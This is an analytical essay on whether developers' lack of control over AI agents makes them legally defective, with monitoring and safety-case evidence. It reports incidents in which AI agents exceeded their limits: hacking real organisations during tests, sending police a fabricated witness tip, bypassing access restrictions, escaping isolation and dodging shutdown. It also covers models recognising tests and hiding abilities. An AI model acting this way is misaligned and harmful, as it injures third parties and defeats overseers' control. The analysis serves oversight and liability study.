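The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did in hacking tests at the time, and the filters for hacking were also off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute noticed the behaviour and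 reported it on 4 August. A configuration error cannot explain the incident, because the model had a legitimate task and was meant to have internet access. It was mainly a failure to control what the model would do.

Other developers have had similar incidents. One in May involved Gemini and three companies' systems, and Google did not disclose it until September. The Next Web also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

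### The false murder tip

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and no hacking was involved. Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it landed on a police page about the murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing somebody who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

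This happened partly because of a gap in the instructions. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A company that wants an agent to look at web pages without changing anything would do better to block form submissions in software than to list everything the agent must not do. But the gap does not explain why the model invented a witness. Most people with the same instructions would have known not to send false evidence to a murder investigation, and the ban on destructive submissions arguably already prohibited doing so.

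Anthropic failed to control Claude's behaviour through either training or instructions, and neither the company nor the police detected the result for more than two months. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that on 28 September Anthropic found in its test logs a tip that Claude had sent 72 days earlier. The company disclosed the tip on 9 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

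The same disclosure included cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of these cases involved US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the hacking incidents. It has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

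### Lack of control, or tests with the safeguards off

People who think developers lack control can cite almost every part of these accounts. Training rewarded cheating, agents acted in ways nobody had planned for, and companies took days to months to find out. The incidents involved several developers and different kinds of task, so they are hard to dismiss as one company's bad luck.

The main reply is that most of these incidents happened in tests, often with safeguards deliberately turned off, and not in products as companies sell them. The Next Web concludes that poor control of the places where companies remove models' restraints is a bigger problem than frontier models escaping. OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident support this view. They measured how often a model tried to break into systems outside its task during ExploitGym, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold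 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI also offers customers a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI found that this second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked.

These results make it much less likely that a customer's coding agent would do what the agents did in July. But OpenAI ran the experiments itself, and a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when millions of people use a product. The reply is also weaker for the police tip, because Anthropic sells the model involved, Claude Haiku 4.5, and filters against hacking would not have stopped it from filling in a form. The alleged hack of the fitness class's booking system also happened in ordinary use.

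The number of incidents also depends on how many opportunities the models had to misbehave. Four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts is fewer than one in 100 million, but Claude had no internet access in most of those transcripts. When the AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking task and a live internet connection, it went beyond its task in 21% of runs. The rate for customers' agents is probably somewhere in between, because many of them have internet access but few are told to hack anything.

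The incidents are also better evidence about some of the four abilities than others. The effects of training remain when a model is put into a product, so bad behavior in tests is a reason to worry about the product too, even if instructions and filters suppress most of it. Detecting and stopping bad behavior depends more on the systems around the model, which differ between tests and products. A company may watch its paying customers' traffic more closely than its own experiments, but trouble should have been easier to notice in the tests, because the companies ran or commissioned most of them and could keep complete records.

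The incidents show that OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably keep powerful agents inside their test environments or find out promptly when one had left. They do not prove that developers have no control over their products.

### Safeguards inside the companies

In October, Gioino reported on a 29 September briefing in Washington where Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warned that companies often run their most powerful models internally without safeguards and before much safety testing. Chan said this was "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", though he did not name one. He also doubted that the tests companies publish before a release represent how they have used the model. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off during their hacking incidents.

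If Chan is right, the models with the greatest abilities often have the fewest restraints. Developers have a good reason to turn filters off in a hacking test, because they want to measure the model's full ability. That doesn't justify turning off monitoring, which can run without interfering with the model. OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model it connects to tools, including during training and tests.

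Anthropic's own risk assessment depends more on its models behaving well than on its ability to contain one that does not. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected faults of character that affect their behaviour everywhere. It rates it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such a fault. It also acknowledges that models may be better at hiding what they can do, or at recognising tests, than it believes.

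On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. These employees' beliefs are weaker evidence than logs, but they may have seen models that no outside tester has.

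Staff at the companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The break-in at Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point.

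## Whether the law treats lack of control as a defect

Courts do not usually call a product defective just because its maker cannot control it. In both the United States and the European Union, a claimant generally has to show that the product fell short of a legal standard of safety and that this caused them harm. A developer's lack of control can help prove the first point, but how much it helps depends on the kind of defect the claimant alleges.

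### Manufacturing, design and warnings

American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a cracked bottle. It has a design defect if its design makes every copy unsafe. It has a warning defect if its maker left out instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe.

An agent that acts against its developer's intentions seems to have a manufacturing defect. For example, if the refund agent's specification includes the rule "never pay a stranger" and the agent pays one, it has departed from what its maker intended. A maker is liable for manufacturing defects no matter how careful it was, so if courts accepted this argument, lack of control over an agent would come close to being a defect in itself.

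Courts would probably reject a claim that a refund agent had a manufacturing defect because it paid a stranger. The usual test compares the item the customer received with others from the same production line, and every customer of the agent received the same model. Ordinary software bugs are similar, since no programmer intends them but every copy has them. A cracked bottle differs from the others before anyone opens it, so it is a poor analogy for one bad run in a million, though a lawyer might draw it.

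The claim would be stronger if something had gone wrong with one customer's copy, such as the company installing it without the filter its other customers have. The configuration error that connected Claude to the internet during hacking tests was that kind of mistake, though nobody had bought the system involved.

To decide whether a product's design is defective, some courts ask whether it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A booking assistant that hacked a gym would fail this test, because consumers do not expect that. The test works less well where consumers have no settled expectations, for example about how often a coding agent may delete the wrong file. It can also make the same agent harder to call defective as news of misbehaving agents spreads, because consumers come to expect less of them.

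Other courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness. They often require the claimant to describe a reasonable alternative design, meaning a change that would have reduced the risk without costing too much or spoiling the product. In the earlier refund example, monitoring prevented more harm than it cost, so someone harmed by an unmonitored agent could propose monitoring as the alternative design. Human approval of every payment cost more than it saved, so customers who lost money despite the monitoring would need to propose a cheaper safeguard, such as sending refunds only to the account that paid for the order.

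A claimant therefore has the strongest case when the alternative is a safeguard outside the model, such as capping payments or withholding a permission. Her case is weakest when the only remedy is a model that reliably follows instructions, because nobody knows how to build one. So a lack of control that the whole industry shares can help the developer under this test. The claimant could still point to a rival's model, since some models cheat far less often than others. She could also argue that the developer should not have given such a model access to money, since withholding that access required no scientific advance.

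Warnings do little for the victims of an agent that does not follow its instructions. A customer who reads that the agent "may behave unexpectedly" still can't tell when it will, and a stranger whose computer it attacks never sees the warning. Claims about missing warnings also fail easily. Under Florida law, a claimant loses if she did not read the warnings that came with the product or already knew about the risk.

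Developers' public statements about the dangers of AI may hurt them more than missing warnings do. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that product liability depends heavily on what a company could foresee and what it knew, and that "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." Courts can award punitive damages against a company that knew of a danger and sold the product anyway. VandeHei and Allen expect companies' lawyers to press executives to be less frank. Their point about candor extends Rane's foreseeability paradox from studying a product to talking about it. In court, the lawyers will presumably answer that their clients spoke openly about the dangers and worked hard to reduce them, which may persuade jurors if the company acted on its own warnings.

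### Garcia v. Character Technologies

None of these tests applies unless the software counts as a product. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, along with the company's founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. According to her complaint, he had become addicted to the app and felt he had fallen in love with one of its characters. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims.

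The court distinguished the characters' words from the way the company had built the app. American courts generally do not treat ideas and expressions as products, and they have rejected claims that a video game inspired a killing. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit alleging that it distracted a driver who hit the plaintiff. Garcia objected to both the content of the conversations and the app's design. She complained that the app did not check users' ages, provide a way to report problems, or let users exclude indecent content, and that its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering. The court in her case held that the app was a product so far as her claims arose from its defects and not from ideas or expressions within it. It was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the characters' output was speech.

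The same distinction would matter for an agent like the one that sent the false murder tip. A lawsuit about letting an agent submit forms to the police without anybody's approval would be about design, and under the reasoning in *Garcia* it would have a better chance than a lawsuit about the tip's wording, which would be about expression.

In that ruling, the court assumed Garcia's allegations were true and decided only that most of the case could go ahead. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

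The court considered control when it ruled on negligence. In Florida, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk has a duty to reduce it if they are in a position to control it. The court found that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it, so their control was a reason to hold them responsible. A developer that lost control of an agent might argue that it had no duty because it could not control the risk. That argument should fail if the developer chose to release the agent, since it controlled that decision. The argument is stronger for a developer whose published model somebody else has altered.

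Congress could settle whether AI is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when one causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Hawley introduce bill allowing victims to sue AI companies*. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for holding a developer liable: careless design, inadequate instructions or warnings, a broken express warranty, and a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Lack of control is not among them, though it could be evidence for several. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue, even over harm that happened before the bill became law, according to *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.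 PolicyRisk still listed the bill as "introduced" in August 2026.

### No damages without damage

If a customer learns that her AI agent could empty her bank account, but it hasn't done so, she usually has no loss for a court to compensate. Buyers sometimes sue on the ground that they paid too much for a product with a hidden danger, but that claim is about the price, and courts often reject it when the product has worked as it should.

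A safety regulator can order a recall before anybody is hurt, because it has to show a danger rather than compensate a victim. A damages claim starts from harm, as people who judge products by their results think it should. The view that a product is unsafe simply because its developer cannot control it therefore fits safety regulation much better than liability.

### Unexpected behaviour in European law

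The European Parliament and Council's directive on *liability for defective products* (2024) deals directly with unexpected behaviour. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by one day. Older products stay under the previous law, from 1985, but the directive treats a chatbot as a new product if a company substantially modifies it through an update or if it changes substantially by continuing to learn.

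Software is a product under the directive whether customers install it or use it online, and AI developers count as manufacturers. The defendants' argument in *Garcia* that the app was a service would therefore fail. Information is not a product, so courts may have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a malfunction or information. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, but a company that builds such software into something it sells is liable for the software's defects.

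A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges are to ask what the public is entitled to expect, so a company cannot make a dangerous product legally safe by listing every conceivable side effect. The word "entitled" should also prevent the perverse effect of the American test, because people who are used to badly behaved agents may still be entitled to better ones.

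The directive requires judges to consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning after sale affects a product's safety. Its recitals, which explain the directive's purpose and guide judges in interpreting it, add that if a company designs a product so that it can "develop unexpected behaviour", the company should still have to answer for any harm that behaviour causes. This is the closest the directive comes to treating lack of control as a defect.

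It is unclear how far this goes. It could cover any agent that surprises its developer, or only products that change after they are sold, which the recital discusses immediately beforehand. The narrower reading would exclude the refund agent if its weights stay fixed, because its tendency to pay strangers was there from the first day, even though nobody knew. But its victim could still rely on the general test, since the public is surely entitled to expect that an agent handling money won't give it to thieves. The choice of reading may therefore matter less than it seems. On either reading, the behaviour has to cause harm.

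### What European law means by control

The directive defines a manufacturer's control much more narrowly than the four abilities that make up developer control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or approves changes to the product, including new components, or if it can supply updates. A company that can update its AI agent therefore has control in this sense even if it cannot predict what the agent will do.

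This kind of control makes a manufacturer liable for longer. Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. If the refund agent worked well in January and a faulty update broke it in March, its maker is responsible for the update. As in the Florida case, control is mainly a reason to hold a company responsible, and the company remains responsible even if it can no longer predict what the product will do.

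### Proving a defect nobody can explain

The person suing normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be very hard with a model whose own developer cannot explain it, so the directive makes proof easier. Suppose that somebody asks an AI assistant to free up space on her home computer, and it deletes her family photographs, of which she has no other copy. Gray Swan saw an agent do something similar to another team's file. Her case might proceed like this:

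1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the logs of what the assistant did. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Deleting photographs that nobody asked it to touch might count too.
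3. If neither presumption applies, but the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works.
4. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that she told the assistant to delete that folder.

A claimant who bears the full burden of proof is usually worse off when nobody can explain the product. The third step reverses this, because under the directive the same difficulty reduces what she has to prove. This gives a developer a reason to build models that people can explain, since it may need the explanation to defend itself.

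The company is also not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anybody to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the product remained in the company's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot use this defence merely because it did not look for the defect.

The defence depends on whether anybody could have discovered the defect, so much will depend on how the court describes that defect. Perhaps nobody could have found the exact wording that makes the refund agent pay a thief. But the whole industry knows that some wordings get past a model's safeguards, and a judge could decide that the defect was letting such an agent pay strangers at all. Even a very rare fault may be discoverable. By the rule of three, a fault that affects one request in a million would probably turn up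 in three million tests, and the wording of the defence makes no allowance for the cost of looking. Member states can also withhold this defence, either by keeping old rules or by making new ones for particular kinds of product.

The company also cannot reduce its liability by blaming the thief or any other third party who helped cause the damage. If the company rents its model from another firm and the model itself is defective, a victim can seek full compensation from either firm.

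### Damage the directive leaves out

The directive covers fewer harms than its treatment of software might suggest. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work. Here is how it would probably treat several cases if they had happened in Europe after 8 December 2026:

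| Case | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's design contributes to a teenager's death | A life | Yes, if the app was defective |
| An assistant deletes family photographs | Private data | Yes, unless she can restore them free of charge |
| The refund agent pays a thief | A customer's money | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| An agent removes somebody from a fitness class | A place in the class | Probably not |
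| A bank's model rates women lower | A loan | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | A company's private code | No, because companies cannot claim |

Victims can still use other laws, such as those on contracts, data protection and discrimination. But the directive would have done little about the incidents of 2026, even if every developer involved had plainly lost control. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither sold the product nor put it into service. This would have given OpenAI another defence against a claim over the Hugging Face break-in, because it had never put the prototype on the market.

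### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies before anybody is hurt. It requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that score people's credit, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, override its output and stop it. The Act separately requires these systems to be robust, meaning that they should keep working properly despite errors and faults. Together, these duties cover much of what developer control means, though they partly concern control by whoever uses the system.

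These duties could also affect damages claims. Once they apply to a product, a claimant who shows that it did not meet one of them may benefit from the directive's presumption of a defect, provided the duty was meant to prevent the sort of damage she suffered. A court could then treat a product without a stop button as defective unless its manufacturer proved otherwise. This is the most direct legal route from lack of control to defect, but it covers only a limited list of high-risk uses, which probably does not include a shop's refund agent.

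The act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption applies to such tests. If they are right, the act, like the product liability directive, does not cover a model that does damage before its release.

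### When nobody can monitor the AI

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it, and that developers should not make models more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them. They start from the incidents of 2026. Independent researchers had to uncover one of these, a May attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems.

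The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in suggests what courts would lose if an AI system's reasoning were unreadable. METR's investigators could read much of the agents' reasoning, which helped them establish what the agents were trying to do. Without it, they could still have learned from logs which computers the agents attacked, but would have known much less about why. A claimant needs to know why the agents acted as they did to identify what was wrong with the design and whether the developer should have noticed it earlier.

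Accountability is possible without readable reasoning from a model, but losing that evidence still does harm, especially to a victim who has to find the flaw in a system she has never seen. Courts already infer people's intent from their actions, and a product liability claim does not require intent. A model's written reasoning can also mislead, as OpenAI's researchers found when o3 wrote less about grading and they could not tell why.

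Courts could make monitoring part of the test for a design defect. If a developer chose a model with hidden reasoning when one with readable reasoning would have worked, a claimant could present the second model as a reasonable alternative design. The claimant would also have to show that reading the reasoning would have prevented the injury. OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face break-in is this kind of evidence.

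American state laws do little to preserve such evidence. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that these laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A company could report a break-in on time and then delete the records that would explain it. European claimants have some protection against this, because a court can presume a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence it has.

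### Defining defect by who controls the risk

Some legal scholars would judge an AI product by its average performance. Under that test, a single crash would not make Waymo's cars defective, because they have serious crashes far less often than human drivers. This test does not require perfection, but it could also excuse a particular fault that the company could have repaired cheaply.

An alternative proposal from law and economics would define a defect by who controls the source of the risk. The party that can prevent a kind of harm most cheaply would pay for it. A manufacturer would pay for harm from production mistakes and from hidden dangers that customers cannot easily judge. Users would bear the cost of harm from obvious dangers, ordinary wear and reckless misuse, unless the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it at little cost.

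For the refund agent, who bears the loss would depend on how each payment went wrong. The shop would bear it if it ignored clear instructions and let the agent pay any account, and the developer would bear it if a thief's message caused the model to skip checking who was asking. An advantage of this rule over treating the agent as a single thing is that it makes each company responsible for the part of the product it can change.

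The proposal's weakness is that AI reduces both sides' control. A shop can do less to steer an autonomous agent than a driver can to steer a car, and the developer cannot fully predict how its product will behave. Where neither can prevent a failure, the proposal still favors holding the developer liable, because it knows more about the risk than its customers and can include the cost in the price, which leads people to use risky agents less. Under this approach, a developer's lack of control would be a reason for it to pay for harm, but would not make the product unsafe when no harm follows. Courts would often struggle to apply the proposal, however, because a bad payment may result from the model, the shop's instructions and the payment software together.

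### Powers to stop a product early

American lawmakers have proposed both harsher penalties after harm and powers to act before it. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley called for new AI regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). American hacking law mainly targets people who break into computers intentionally. A developer can deny intent if an agent breaks in against the developer's wishes, so lack of control may currently protect the developer from prosecution. The bill appears meant to close that gap. In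 October, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, comes closer to making lack of control unlawful in itself. A developer of one of the most powerful systems would break the law if it could not slow or stop the system, even if the system had hurt nobody. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order the slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. The bill covers only the last of the four abilities that make up control, which is stopping and correcting a system.

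Senator John Kennedy has a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. In September, he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, but the Senate blocked the attempt, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection can block such a request, so the outcome does not show that most senators opposed the bill.

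In June 2026, the Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the wider arrangement a licensing system in practice, although President Trump's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The case shows that officials can take a model off the market quickly without first proving a defect in court. But export controls are meant to restrict what foreigners can obtain, and they are a poor substitute for safety rules that specify in advance how much control a developer needs.

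*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under negotiation in the Senate that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would shift much of the burden of proof to developers. In a lawsuit, an injured person generally has to show that a product was defective, but under the draft a developer might have to show, before anyone was injured, that its precautions were reasonable. Officials would have to decide what evidence to accept.

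## What evidence would show adequate control

In nuclear power and several other industries, a company writes an assurance case, which engineers usually call a safety case, to explain what its evidence proves. If a developer had to show its precautions were reasonable and sent officials only test results, incident reports and shutdown procedures, the officials would have to work that out themselves from thousands of pages.

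### An assurance case, step by step

Suppose that a small shop uses the refund agent as its support assistant. The model can request a refund, but ordinary software makes the payment. That software rejects any refund over $50, and after 200 refunds it makes no more until the next day. The shop's assurance case might look like this:

1. The claim is that the assistant's refunds cannot cost the shop more than $10,000 in a day.
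2. The conditions of use set out where the claim applies: in this shop, with this payment software, in US dollars, and only while the assistant has no other way to move money.
3. The argument connects the evidence to the claim. Every refund goes through the payment software, which allows at most 200 refunds of at most $50, and 200 × $50 = $10,000.
4. The evidence supports each part of the argument. It could include the software's code, tests of both limits, a list of the assistant's permissions, and bank statements that match the software's count.
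5. The defeaters are facts that would make the argument fail. For example, the assistant might also be able to issue gift cards, or two requests that arrive together might both count as the 200th. The shop records how it checked for each one.

Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise a proposed AI safety case that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A low score on a hacking test might mean that the model cannot hack, or that the testers gave it poor tools. The argument has to explain why the score shows that the model cannot hack.

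Writing the argument down also exposes its assumptions. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a company that will release a coding assistant if it passes 1,000 tests. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write code with security holes. If a misaligned assistant wrote such code in 1% of all tasks, its chance of passing every test would be about 1 in 23,000 ($0.99^{1000}$), so a clean result would be very reassuring. But a misaligned assistant that can tell tests from real work would pass them all too, and the company's estimate would stay at 50%. The company's confidence therefore depends on assuming that a misaligned assistant would misbehave as often in tests as in real work, and a table of test scores would not show that assumption.

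### Why a limit outside the model can be stronger evidence than tests

If the assistant passed 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03% on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. That bound doesn't limit the cost of each failure. If the assistant could pay any amount, a single mistake might empty the shop's account.

The payment limits cap refund losses at $10,000 a day whatever the model does, even if a thief could dictate every word it writes. The cap does not depend on how the developer trained the model or whether the model can recognise a test. If the developer replaces the model, the shop has to repeat its tests of the assistant, but the limits still apply.

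The limits are also much easier to check. A tester can try refunds of $50.00 and $50.01, then the 200th and 201st refunds of the day, then two requests at the same moment. These few tests would be poor evidence about a model, but they are good evidence about the limits because a programmer wrote the rule as two comparisons, and the tester can read the code to confirm that it contains nothing else.

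But the limits cover only one kind of harm:

| What could go wrong | Do the payment limits help? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays thieves | Yes, they cap the loss | Paying only the account that paid for the order |
| It denies valid claims | No | Letting customers appeal to a person |
| It reveals another customer's address | No | Giving it only the current customer's records |
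| It promises a refund the shop does not owe | They limit the payment, not the promise | Having a person confirm promises |
| It insults customers | No | A filter, which may miss some insults |

Even the refund loss, at $10,000 a day, could cost the shop $3.65 million in a year if nobody noticed. Because the count restarts at midnight, 200 refunds just before it and 200 just after could cost $20,000 within minutes. The limits can also harm honest customers, who have to wait until the next day if a fraudster uses up all 200 refunds early in the morning.

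No similar calculation is possible for an agent with open access to the web. The shop can multiply $50 by 200 because it knows the most that one refund can cost. The harm from one click has no known maximum because it depends on the website's software, which someone else controls. Submitting a form might sign the agent up for a newsletter or send false evidence to the police. A spending limit would cap the agent's purchases but not the damage it does to strangers.

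Agents with such access acted against real people and organisations in hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer can reduce the danger by limiting the agent to a few named websites, or by letting it read pages but not submit anything. An agent that can only read may still leak information by putting it into the web addresses it requests.

A limit outside the model is evidence of adequate control only while it holds. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around controls meant to isolate them. The shop's limits are harder to get around than those of a sandbox full of hacking tools, because the assistant can only send the payment software a name and an amount. They would be much weaker if the assistant could also edit that software.

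### Evidence for each of the four abilities

Where no outside limit covers a harm, a developer has to show that it controls the product in other ways.

To show that it can determine what the assistant does, the shop needs written rules and a compliance rate, which is the share of cases in which the assistant follows them. Frontier developers have begun to publish such rules, called model specifications, for their models, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on writing them. If the assistant breaks the shop's rules in 25 of 5,000 test conversations, its compliance rate is 99.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 99.3% to 99.7%. The shop should report compliance with each rule separately, since 25 curt replies and 25 leaked addresses would give the same overall rate.

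A high rate could also mean that the model would have behaved that way without any instructions. The shop can check by changing a rule, for example by cutting the refund deadline from 60 days to 30. If the assistant applies the new deadline and still follows the other rules, the shop has better evidence that its instructions determine the assistant's behaviour.

Like any test result, a compliance rate may not hold when real use differs from the tests. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) gives the same warning about its statistical certificates for AI systems that answer questions about medical images. A compliance rate is also weaker evidence if the rules are vague and graders read them generously, or if the model can detect that it is being tested.

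To show that it can predict the assistant, the shop has to write down forecasts before release and compare them with what happens. It might make 20 forecasts, each with a range it expects to be right 90% of the time, such as 40 to 80 wrong denials in the first 10,000 claims. About 18 of the 20 results should fall inside their ranges. If the forecasts are independent and the ranges are sound, the chance that 15 or fewer will is about 4%. A result that bad would suggest the shop understands its assistant less well than it thought, even if the assistant did better than forecast every time it fell outside a range.

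A forecaster could cheat by predicting between 0 and 10,000 wrong denials, a range bound to be right. A standard scoring rule, in which lower scores are better, discourages this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing it. For 90% ranges, the penalty is 20 points for each unit by which the result falls outside the range. If 50 denials turn out to be wrong, the range of 40 to 80 scores 40 points and the range of 0 to 10,000 scores 10,000.

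Forecasts of this kind have to be checked against real outcomes. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) conjectures that no system can prove its own confidence scores accurate without correctly labelled data from outside. The method is weakest for disasters, because a forecast of one disaster in a thousand years would take far too long to check.

The shop can show that it can detect faults by planting some and counting how many its monitoring finds. Suppose a manager secretly inserts 200 improper refunds over a month, all to accounts the shop controls, and the monitoring flags 184. The detection rate is 92%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 87% to 95%. If the monitoring also flagged 46 real improper refunds, it probably missed about four more, since $46/0.92 = 50$. That estimate assumes the planted faults were as hard to spot as the real ones.

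The shop should also report how long it took somebody to act on each fault, including the slowest case. An alarm is not enough if staff then let the agents carry on, as OpenAI's staff did in June. The results will look too good if staff know a drill is under way, or if the planted faults are all of kinds the monitoring was built to find. Monitoring of frontier models also became less dependable in 2026, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

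The shop can run timed drills to show that it can stop and correct the assistant. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. Nine days later, it described its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), these include a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order.

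An agent that takes ten actions a second would take 350 in those 35 seconds. If nobody noticed a problem for nine hours, it would take 324,000 before anyone tried to stop it. A fast stop is of little use without fast detection, so a developer should report the total time from the first bad action to the last.

A drill should also test rollback, which means restoring an earlier version of the product and undoing what the faulty one did. The shop can report how long this took and what share of the actions it could reverse. It can ask a bank to return a payment, but it cannot undo showing one customer another customer's address. Drills on a well-behaved agent during office hours are weak evidence about a real emergency at night. They can also miss copies that nobody knew were running, as OpenAI's first shutdown did in July.

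### Why nobody can prove good behaviour in general

All these figures leave some chance of failure, so a mathematical proof that a model always behaves well would be better. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved a theorem that rules out any general method for finding such proofs. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly sort all programs into those that have it and those that don't.

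No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever pay a stranger. Suppose one could. For any calculation, we could write a program that carries it out and then pays a stranger. That program pays a stranger exactly when the calculation finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any calculation will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

The theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written. For example, a computer can easily check whether a program's description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). The theorem also rules out only a checker that works for every program, so an engineer can still prove that one particular program never pays a stranger, especially if she wrote the program to make the proof easy.

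Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to today's language models. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, explains that the theorem requires a computer without limits, whereas these models have a fixed limit on their input and finite numerical precision. In principle, somebody could check every possible input, but there are far too many. All known methods, even cleverer ones, can take exponentially longer as the network grows, because checking even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete.

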